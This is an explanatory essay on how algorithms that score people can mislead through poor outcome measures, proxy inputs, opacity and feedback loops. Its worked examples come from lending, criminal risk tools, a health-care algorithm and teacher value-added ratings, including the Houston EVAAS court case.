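# Proxy Variables, Opacity and Feedback Loops in Algorithms That Score People

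## How a scoring algorithm is built and where it can fail

A scoring algorithm turns records about a person or place into a score, a number or rank that an organisation uses to decide how to treat that person or place. Lenders score credit applicants, employers score job candidates, courts score defendants, police forces score neighbourhoods, and school systems score teachers and pupils. Some of these algorithms are short lists of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Others come from machine learning, in which a program works out from past cases how much each piece of data should count.

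Scoring in consumer credit has a long and well-documented history. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), most national lenders in the United States had adopted scoring by the 1970s, moving away from having loan officers judge each applicant from experience. The Board concluded that scoring had made decisions faster and cheaper and had raised the share of applications that lenders approve. The practice is still spreading. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), written for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, maps 448 firms that score borrowers from newer kinds of data, such as mobile-money transactions, call records and location. Few of those firms fully automate the process.

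### Building a loan score

Suppose a lender offers loans of $1,000 and wants to know which applicants are reliable. Reliability is the target trait, but no database contains it. The lender therefore picks a recorded outcome (machine-learning papers call it the label), which is an event that its files contain, and builds the score to predict that event. Here the outcome is falling 90 days or more behind on a payment within 18 months, or "default" for short. The Federal Reserve Board used a similar measure when it built its own model.

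Default is a target proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the trait, and a poor one can undermine every later step. A borrower who skipped meals to keep up her payments counts as a success, while one who fell behind during a hospital stay and later paid in full counts as a failure. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), Barocas and Selbst made the general point to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, that reasonable people define a "good" employee differently and that each definition can affect protected groups differently. Protected groups are those covered by discrimination law, for example by race, sex, age or disability.

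More data will not fix a bad outcome measure. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she improves its results for women by adding pictures of them. Her colleague uses past human ratings to predict the suitability of job candidates. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes because the ratings were the problem. Random errors average out in a large enough sample, but errors that affect one group more than another do not. For example, if a factory watches some workers more closely than others, it will record a larger share of their mistakes, however many years of data it collects.

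The lender next collects past cases, each with two dated snapshots of the borrower's file. The earlier snapshot supplies the data that will feed the score, and the later one supplies the outcome. The Board took its snapshots on June 30, 2003 and December 31, 2004. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes the same method at the company behind a widely used American credit score, with 24 months between snapshots and a sample limited to people who had repayments to observe. That restriction is hard to avoid, and it produces selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. The lender has no record of how the applicants it refused would have behaved. The Board thought it reasonable to expect that they would have done worse on average, but an average can't be used to identify the ones who would have repaid.

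The lender then chooses inputs, the data it will use to compute the score. The Board started with 312 candidates from credit files and kept the 19 that best predicted default. US law bars lenders from using race, sex and national origin in such models and restricts their use of age, but an input can still carry information about a protected group without naming it, which makes it an input proxy. One of the Board's 19 inputs was the average age of a person's accounts, which is necessarily low for young people. When the Board dropped it from the part of the model that covered people with clean records, average scores rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale for people under 30 and by 6.7 points for recent immigrants.

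In a further test, the Board re-estimated the weights so that they could not absorb the effect of age, and under-30s scored slightly lower still. Account age evidently also predicted repayment among people of the same age, so its predictive value did not come only from its link with youth.

Fitting the weights comes next. A program tries different weights until the predicted risks match the recorded outcomes in the past cases as closely as it can make them. With only two inputs, the result might look like this, where *m* is the number of payments missed in the past year and *a* is the average age of the applicant's accounts in years:

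z = −1.0 + 0.8*m* − 0.15*a*

risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts any value of z into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose Dana, who is 24, and Martin, who is 58, have each missed one payment. Dana's accounts are two years old on average, so her z is −0.5 and her risk is 38%. Martin's average twelve years, so his z is −2.0 and his risk is 12%.

With the formula, Dana could work out that her risk would have been 21% without the missed payment. Most applicants never see a formula. The Board noted that firms that develop credit scores treat their models as property and publish only general descriptions. Opacity means that the people a score affects, or the people who use it, cannot tell how it was produced. When a model has thousands of inputs, even the lender's staff may understand a score no better than the applicant does. The Board also found loan officers' judgement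 opaque, since two officers at the same firm could weigh the same file differently.

To turn a risk estimate such as 38% into a decision, the lender sets a threshold, which it can derive from its own costs. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default loses $700, lending is profitable on average whenever (1 − p) × 300 is greater than p × 700, which means whenever the risk p is below 30%. Under this rule, Martin gets his loan and Dana does not. Some real systems also use a simple threshold. Eshandi, a Zambian lender that Singhal and ElShazly studied, automatically approves very small loans when its score, on which higher is better, exceeds 0.9. The 30% threshold is calculated correctly, but the calculation counts a mistaken refusal only as $300 of lost income and leaves out the harm to Dana.

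The lender refuses Dana's application, so she borrows from a payday lender at a far higher rate and misses two more payments. Her next application shows three missed payments, and her estimated risk is 75%. The first estimate now looks accurate, but the refusal helped make it true. Jason Collins describes the same sequence in *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction* (2017), a review of the mathematician's book. A prediction that comes true partly because people acted on it is called self-fulfilling.

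Finally, the lender retrains the model on new results, which include Dana's later defaults elsewhere but leave out the applicants it refused who found no other credit. A feedback loop forms when decisions based on a score shape the data used for later scores. Police patrols assigned using crime forecasts can also create one, because officers record more crime where they patrol.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

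The loan score uses two kinds of proxy. The model predicts default, which stands in for reliability, and one of its inputs is account age, which partly stands in for a person's age. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes the two kinds using the example of a parole board. The board wants to know who will reoffend, but its files show only who was convicted again, so reconviction is the target proxy. A prisoner's old postcode is an input proxy because it can reveal race. Tschantz focuses on input proxies like the postcode and sets aside target proxies like reconviction as a different sort of "proxying".

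The remedies also differ. Deleting postcodes from a model stops them from revealing race, but a badly chosen outcome has to be replaced separately. The same kind of record can cause both problems. Suresh and Guttag give the example of COMPAS, a risk tool in American criminal justice, which took earlier arrests as inputs, while evaluators judged its predictions against new arrests. Where police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, both the inputs and the arrests used to check the predictions are distorted.

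*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that removing the protected attribute does not eliminate input proxies, because other inputs, alone or in combination, still encode it, as names on a résumé encode gender. Removing every correlated input as well can mean losing useful predictors. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would soon quit, found that the distance between home and work was among its best predictors, but dropped it because segregated housing ties distance to race. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious rule for how strong such a correlation must be to cause concern, or how useful an input must be to justify keeping it. Tschantz treats being a proxy as a matter of degree and distinguishes an input's capacity to reveal race from the model's actual use of that capacity.

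### Counting the errors

Before adopting the score, the lender can test it on 100 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. The score flags everyone with a risk of 30% or more.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group in which the recorded outcome occurs, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have that outcome, here 12 of 24, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of people who repaid that the score wrongly flagged, here 12 of 80, or 15%. Precision and the false positive rate reflect the same 12 mistakes, so a vendor can truthfully report that the score wrongly flags only 15% of good borrowers even though half the people it flags are good borrowers.

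Overall accuracy is less informative than either. The score classifies 80 of the 100 people correctly (12 plus 68), but so would a rule that flagged nobody.

Precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose the lender moves to a town where only 5% of borrowers default, and the score still catches 60% of defaulters and flags 15% of the rest. In every 1,000 people, it would flag 30 who default and about 143 who repay. Precision falls from 50% to about 17%, even though the formula is the same.

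A score is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual default rates, so that about 20% of people given a 20% risk default. The 12 defaults among the 24 flagged borrowers would match an average predicted risk of 50%. If the average had been 35%, the score would have understated their risk, but the table would be the same. A score can be calibrated for a whole population but not for a group within it. The Federal Reserve Board found that Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than others with the same credit score, and Asian borrowers less often. The credit files had no data on wealth or employment, and differences in these may explain some of the gap.

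Once the lender starts refusing the people it flags, it can no longer fill in the top row of the table. It can still count the 8 defaults among the 76 people it accepts, and it will welcome the drop in the default rate from 20% to about 11%. But it will have no record that 12 of the people it refused would have repaid.

### O’Neil's account

*Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) brought these problems to a wide readership. O'Neil uses the title as a name for models that are opaque, large in scale and damaging. A model is opaque if people cannot see how it treats them, or even that it exists. It is large in scale if it reaches, or could reach, large numbers of people. It is damaging if it works against the interests of many of them.

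She applies the test to the LSI–R, a questionnaire for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. Prisoners do not learn how their answers become a score. At least 24 American states used the questionnaire when she wrote, and judges in some of them consulted the score at sentencing. Scale matters to an individual because it removes second chances. A borrower whom one lender misjudges can try another, unless all lenders use the same score.

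Owen King, reviewing *Weapons of Math Destruction* for Loyola University Chicago, observes that the three criteria identify harmful models without explaining how they arise. O'Neil comes closer to explaining this when she contrasts models whose makers discover their errors with models whose makers never do. Baseball statisticians get results from twelve or thirteen games a day in season, compare them with their forecasts and adjust their models. If Amazon began recommending lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would collapse and its engineers would fix the fault. Washington's school district, by contrast, dismissed 206 teachers over their ratings and had no way to learn whether it had chosen the right ones. Similarly, an employer who screens applicants by credit score never finds out which of the people it rejected would have been good workers.

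O'Neil also credits baseball with using relevant data, such as balls, strikes and hits, where other modellers fall back on "proxies". She uses that word for stand-in data generally, which covers both senses of the term.

The contrast is sharper in the book than in practice. The invented lender gets only partial feedback. It learns which of its loans go bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so retraining can correct mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. Even baseball models have this gap, because a player kept on the bench produces no statistics. O'Neil's remark that profit often serves as a stand-in for truth fits the lender, whose profits can rise no matter how many good borrowers it refuses.

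Reviewers' main objection is that the human decisions a score replaces may be worse. Collins complains that O'Neil dwells on the algorithm's errors and says little about the errors of the people who made the decisions before. He adds that human lenders never find out about the good borrowers they rejected either.

### The order of checks

Anyone judging a real score should start with what it predicts, because every error rate is calculated as if the recorded outcome were the truth. They should then check the inputs for stand-ins for race, sex, age and poverty, and examine how the score is computed, using legal rights to obtain reasons if necessary. Next, they should examine the data to find out whose outcomes were never recorded, whether decisions based on the score feed into its later versions, and whether the treatment people receive brings about the predicted outcome. An audit comparing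 outcomes across groups can reveal a disparity even when the formula is secret, but what the disparity means depends on the earlier findings. Finally, they should check whether decisions made with the score turn out better than the human decisions they replace.

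## Checking what the score is trained to predict

The first check needs only a sheet of paper. Write down the target trait in terms that the people relying on the score would accept. Beside it, write the recorded outcome exactly as the data define it, including the time window. Then list everything that could give a person one without the other, and mark the items that probably affect some groups more than others. For three scores, the sheet might look like this:

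| Score | Target trait | Recorded outcome | What can make them differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Reliability as a borrower | A payment 90 days late within 18 months | Illness, job loss, hardship that a borrower hides by cutting back on food |
| Court risk | Committing a violent crime | Any new arrest within two years | Unreported and unsolved crimes, wrongful arrests, arrests for minor offences, where police patrol |
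| Extra medical care | Need for care | Medical spending next year | Transport, working hours, child care, trust in doctors |

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that courts should care about whether a defendant will commit a violent crime. The outcome that COMPAS predicts differs from that target in two ways. It includes nonviolent offenses, so an arrest for shoplifting counts as a failure. It also misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest, so an assault that nobody reports counts as a success.

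### Reliability and validity

Each such substitution rests on assumptions that need testing. Social scientists have long had methods for doing this, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies them to algorithms.

Reliability, in the technical sense, means that measuring an unchanged thing twice gives about the same answer. The system behind Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, was unreliable because it added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window that began when the person applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on March 30 and April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so receive less benefit. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and comparing the results. Value-added ratings of teachers, which rely on pupils' test scores, can also swing widely from one year to the next.

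Construct validity is how well a measure captures the trait it is meant to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid. An insurer knows its spending on each patient to the cent, but spending may still be a poor measure of how ill the patient is.

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Someone checking arrests as a measure of offending would ask whether the figures look plausible (face validity) and whether arrests cover all offending and nothing else (content validity). They would compare arrests with other sound measures of offending (convergent validity) and look for signs that arrests also reflect something else, such as where police patrol (discriminant validity). They would ask whether the measure predicts other facts that should be related to offending (predictive validity) and whether it supports what researchers already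 know about offending (hypothesis validity). They would also look at what happens to people when an organisation acts on the measure (consequential validity).

The tests that developers usually run cover little of this. Testing a model on cases held back from training shows only how well it predicts the recorded outcome. Comparing it with a rival product can also be falsely reassuring. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests in place of crimes, because the tools share the same flaw.

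### Why errors that differ by group do more harm

Averaging cancels out random errors but not errors that differ by group, such as those in the factory that watches some workers more closely. Men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would still overstate the height difference between the sexes.

Arrest records can contain the same kind of error. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom commit one offence during the year. If half of the offences in group A lead to an arrest, but only a quarter of those in group B do, and police arrest nobody wrongly, the records will show 100 arrests in group A and 50 in group B. A perfect predictor of arrest would rate group A as twice as risky, although the two groups offend equally.

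Suppose a court detains anyone whose predicted risk of arrest is above 8%. It would detain members of group A whose chance of offending is above 16%, but members of group B only if their chance is above 32%. Checking the score against arrests would not reveal the problem, because the score is calibrated for arrest in both groups.

If police had instead missed offences at random, with 37.5% leading to arrest in both groups, the recorded rate would have been 7.5% in each. The score would have understated everyone's risk of offending, but equally for both groups.

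The arrest figures alone can't show which situation applies. The rates would also be 10% and 5% if half of all offences led to arrest in both groups and group B offended half as often as group A. Distinguishing the two situations requires outside evidence of how often offences lead to arrest.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more inputs can make this kind of error worse. Suppose two people, one from group A and one from group B, each have three past arrests. On average, people in group A commit six offences for every three arrests, and people in group B commit twelve, so the person from group B has probably offended more often and may be more likely to offend again. But if the model also receives each person's neighbourhood, and group A lives where policing is heavier, it will tend to give the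 person from group A the higher risk score, because that person is more likely to be arrested for any new offence.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for models in which an extra input has a linear effect. Leaving that input out makes predictions of the true outcome more accurate if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse. Where the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise, the usual advice to include more inputs holds.

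They illustrated the rule with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. Because nobody knew which of these people had really reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. A model using age and past arrests did better without location whenever the simulated people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record. Adding location helped when they offended sufficiently more. Whether to include location therefore depended on true reoffending rates, which could not be determined from the arrest data.

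### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Illness is easier to verify than offending, and the best measured case of a misleading recorded outcome comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

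The score was meant to measure a patient's need for care, and it was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

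At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Yet the algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a calibration check against recorded spending would have shown little wrong.

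This is because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and child care, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors. Black patients also had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, and lower costs for surgery and specialists.

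To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No score could be expected to match this result, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have.

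A second experiment better indicates what a designer could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way, changing only the recorded outcome each was trained to predict, and tested them on patients whose data was not used in training. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
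|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that wants to save money. But care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and the model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much of that avoidable spending (18.2%) as the model trained on total costs (18.7%).

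Doctors' review of the scores corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had randomly enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

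A count of chronic conditions is itself a target proxy. Patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the barriers to care that reduce spending may also leave illness undiagnosed. If they do, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Criminal justice has no measure of offending as direct as a blood test is of illness. Many researchers accept that drug arrests depend on where police look, but regard arrests for violent crime as a sounder measure because officers have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests that view on police reports to the FBI from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. It uses about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim whom police had recorded as Black or White. The table gives the percentage of incidents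 that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For these crimes, police were less likely to arrest Black offenders, the opposite of what critics of risk tools usually worry about. The difference was large for robbery and assault.

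Geography accounts for much of the difference in arrest rates. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders there were Black. Police in the Nashville area made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders there were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

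The two cities' arrest rates are close to those of the invented groups A and B. A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would tend to understate the risk of reoffending among people like those in Memphis.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating assaults on Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. If they are right about police effort, the neglect that makes some Black offenders look safer in arrest records also leaves Black victims with less protection. The data can't show whether either explanation is right, and the researchers drew no causal conclusion. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the link between race and arrest was mostly small, and its direction changed with the victim's race and the kind of police agency.

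The data also cover only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent crimes. Most Hispanic people appear in the records as White.

The type of offence distorts arrest records as well. Across all incidents in the 16 states, police made arrests in 24% of rapes and 50% of aggravated assaults. A tool that predicts rearrest may therefore rate a sex offender as safer than a violent offender who is no more likely to reoffend.

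For drug crime, the evidence fits the critics' expectation better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) later combined several kinds of crime in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They calculated four risk scores then in use for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. With each score rescaled to a 0–100 range, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than White people of similar age, sex and arrest history.

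The researchers then estimated how many offences had not led to arrest. They used national surveys to work out an arrest rate for each type of offence and demographic group, and applied a simple formula:

total offences = recorded arrests / arrest rate

They added a share of the missing offences to the records of people in the sample and matched the people again. Black people now scored 4.5 to 11.0 points higher than White people with similar records of offending. This larger gap is a rough estimate because it depends on invented offences and assumes that national arrest rates apply in one Texas county.

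These results don't necessarily conflict with the FBI data. Zilka and colleagues included drug, drink-driving and property offences, and took arrest rates from surveys instead of police files. A score based on violent arrests could understate Black defendants' risk on average while a score that counts drug arrests overstates it, so no single adjustment for race would correct both.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a review of the field, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) found that most tests for racial bias in risk assessment tools effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending.

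### What a designer can change

The simplest remedy is to train the score to predict a better outcome that is already in the files, as chronic conditions were at the hospital. Courts have fewer outcomes to choose from, but a narrower one can help. Some tools predict only violence against an intimate partner, which avoids mixing crimes with very different arrest rates. A narrower outcome would not remove the difference between Memphis and Nashville. Each city could build its own tool, but Fogliato and colleagues note that most places lack the data.

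A designer can also combine several outcomes into one index, as the health algorithm's manufacturer did. Someone must then decide how much weight each outcome gets. If cost dominated the index, most of the old disparity would return.

Collecting new measurements of the true outcome is more expensive, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest doing it for only a small part of the population. A sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to show which model works best. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that records for 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three outcomes in the hospital experiment.

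For crime, researchers can use surveys of victims and people's own reports of offending, although the self-report studies mostly cover young people in a few places. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends also studying how a risk tool affects crime rates, because rearrest alone can mislead.

Designers who have to use a poor outcome measure can still choose their inputs more carefully. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict medical costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital data. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128 that all described current health, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses. It also selected more Black patients.

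The remaining choice is not to use a score. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should not use a measurement if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. There is also a practical case against using a score if the differences listed on the sheet are large, fall unequally on different groups and cannot be measured, because later tests will not show whether the score identifies the right people. A court could still give the judge a defendant's record of convictions without turning it into a probability of reoffending.

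## Testing the scores used for teachers, exam grades and pupil need

Schools test most of their pupils every year, so they hold better outcome data than courts do. Education authorities have used such data to decide which teachers to dismiss, what grades to award when a pandemic stopped exams, and which pupils should qualify their schools for extra funding. Researchers can check each use for reliability and validity.

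### How a value-added model rates a teacher

A district that wants to measure teaching quality can't simply compare test results, because some teachers get classes that start well ahead. A value-added model tries to allow for the starting point. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) describes the usual form, which predicts each pupil's test score from earlier scores and other background data and includes a term for the teacher. With a single earlier score, the equation is:

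y = a + bx + t + e

Here *y* is the pupil's score this year, *x* is last year's score, *t* is the teacher's effect and *e* is everything else that affected the result. A program estimates *a* and *b* from many pupils.

Suppose a state test has an average of 200 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 25, and the program finds that *a* is 40 and *b* is 0.8. A pupil who scored 190 last year has a predicted score of 192. If she scores 199, her surplus is 7 points. The model averages the surpluses across the class and credits the result to the teacher. Ms Lee, an invented teacher, has 25 pupils:

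| Pupil | Last year | Predicted | This year | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 192 | 199 | +7 |
| B | 215 | 212 | 190 | −22 |
| C | 170 | 176 | 181 | +5 |
| The other 22 pupils combined | | | | −90 |
| Whole class | | | | −100 |

Her value-added rating is −100 / 25, or −4 points.

Much of that could be chance. With these figures, pupils' scores typically differ from their predictions by about 15 points, because of illness, trouble at home or lucky guesses. Averaging over 25 pupils divides the error by the square root of 25, which leaves a standard error of 3 points. The 95% range for Ms Lee's effect therefore runs from about −10 to +2. If pupil B had flu on the day and would otherwise have scored 220, that one illness lowered Ms Lee's rating from −2.8 to −4.

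How much this matters depends on how much teachers' true effects differ. Suppose those effects have a standard deviation of 3 points. Teachers would then account for 1.4% of the variation in pupils' scores, near the bottom of the 1% to 14% range that the American Statistical Association reports from most studies. Half of the variation in ratings would be noise. In any year, about one in eleven exactly average teachers would get a rating of −4 or worse. The best guess at Ms Lee's true effect would be −2, and she would have roughly a one-in-six chance of being better than average.

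Her rating would also change from year to year, even if nobody's teaching did. The correlation between one year's ratings and the next would be only 0.5, and 56% of the teachers in the bottom fifth would move out of it the following year. Real ratings are similarly unstable. McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues found year-to-year correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary teachers in Florida and 0.3 to 0.7 for middle school teachers in *The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (2009).

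Using three years of data would cut Ms Lee's standard error from 3 points to about 1.7, but it would not help a teacher whom the model undervalues every year. The American Statistical Association gives the example of gifted pupils and pupils with disabilities, whose scores may rise less than a poorly specified model predicts.

### Whether the ratings measure teaching

If a principal regularly gives one teacher the pupils whose parents pay for tutoring, the model will count the gains from tutoring toward that teacher's score every year.

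Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) produced the best-known evidence that such sorting matters little by studying what happened when teachers moved, in two papers titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*. If a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves a school and an average one arrives, and the ratings measure teaching, the school's fourth-grade results should fall by the amount the ratings predict. In a large urban district, results changed almost exactly as predicted. The economists also linked school records to tax records for more than a million children and found that pupils of highly rated teachers were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults.

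Rothstein (2017) repeated the analysis in North Carolina and reproduced the main results. But he found that staff changes coincided with changes in pupils' prior-year scores, which the arriving teacher could not have caused. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the variation due to bias was 10% to 35% as large as the variation due to teachers' real effects. He also found the long-run results too sensitive to the choice of controls to support strong conclusions. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that the link with earlier scores was partly mechanical. For instance, a teacher who moves up a grade may have taught the same pupils the year before, so those pupils' earlier scores help determine the teacher's rating.

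The two sides disagree about the size of the bias, but even by Rothstein's highest estimate, real teacher effects are larger than the bias. That supports using ratings to compare large groups of teachers, such as the graduates of two training programmes, much more than it supports dismissing an individual teacher such as Ms Lee.

A few districts have gone further and assigned teachers to classes at random. The American Statistical Association reports that in these studies, teachers' earlier ratings correlated positively with their new pupils' gains, but generally at less than 0.5. Noise alone could explain much of why the correlations fell short of 1, since even an unbiased rating would reach only 0.5 in the invented state.

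All these experiments took place where little depended on the ratings, and the ASA warned that the results might not carry over to decisions about pay or dismissal. Its statement endorses careful use of statistical models and mostly sets conditions, such as always reporting the margin of error. Opponents of value-added models often cite the statement as a rejection of them, but the Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* disputes that reading, with reason. The American Educational Research Association was more critical, and cautioned in its own statement against using the models for high-stakes decisions about educators.

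### Sarah Wysocki and the gaming of test scores

Washington's public schools dismissed Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, in 2011. Her observers had called her "creative" and "motivating", according to *Firing of D.C. teacher reveals flaws in value-added evaluation* (2012), a Washington Post column, but her pupils' test results were low. Her value-added score made up half of her overall rating under IMPACT, the district's evaluation system.

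Wysocki suspected that her rating was low because her pupils' earlier scores had been inflated. Bill Turque, reporting for the Post, found that 14 of her 25 pupils had come from an elementary school where the test publisher had noticed an unusual number of wrong answers erased and replaced with right ones. About 29% of that school's fourth-graders had scored at the advanced level in reading, roughly five times the district average. Wysocki said that some children who arrived with high scores could barely read. Nobody proved that cheating had lowered her rating, and the district let her dismissal stand.

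The equation shows how much inflated scores could lower the next teacher's rating. Suppose someone had added 15 points to the earlier scores of 14 children in a class of 25. The model would expect each of them to score 12 points more this year (0.8 × 15), which raises the average prediction for the class by 6.7 points. An exactly average teacher would then tend to get a rating of −6.7, more than two standard errors below zero. The previous year's teacher would get a higher rating than they deserved.

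This is an extreme case of gaming, which means improving a measured result without improving the trait it stands for. Much gaming is legal. The American Statistical Association warned that teachers might spend more time on test preparation and less on material with longer-term benefits, and colleges have found ways to raise the figures used to rank them. Gaming can also make a measure less valid after an organisation adopts it. A previously observed correlation between test gains and good teaching may weaken once teachers' jobs depend on the test. A district can check for this by giving a sample of pupils a second test that has no consequences for teachers. If gains on the main test don't appear on the second, they probably don't reflect learning.

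### Houston's scores that nobody could check

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated teachers with EVAAS, a value-added system licensed from the software company SAS. The software divided each teacher's estimate by its standard error to get an index, then sorted the indexes into five bands. An index below −2 counted as "well below" average growth. Ms Lee's estimate of −4 would give an index of −1.33 and put her in the "below" band. Without pupil B's flu, her index would be −0.93, which Houston classed as no detectable difference.

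The district acted on these bands. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that in 2012 Houston set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In the following years, it reported that 20% to 25% of them left each year. It also judged principals partly on whether the district met the goal.

The Houston Federation of Teachers and nine teachers sued in 2014, claiming, among other things, that the district was denying them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away a job it has promised. In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith allowed that claim to proceed. SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district admitted that it neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. According to Ravitch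 (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, Rothstein testified for the teachers and Friedman for the district. Rothstein could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher had.

Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's rating. The judge concluded from this that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

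Smith relied on a 1982 case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over urine tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith thought Houston's teachers had a stronger case, because drug tests are well established and the measurement of "effectiveness" is not. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not use secret scores to dismiss people if that denied them a fair procedure.

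The ruling on this point concerned only whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly by its own rules, with the right data. That is a more basic requirement than reliability or validity. The court rejected the teachers' argument that the scores did not measure effectiveness, because the constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its goal, and allows governments to use "blunt tools". Rothstein had agreed that there was good evidence of a correlation between EVAAS scores and teachers' effects on test results. A court can therefore uphold the use of a score on much weaker evidence of validity than a careful employer should want.

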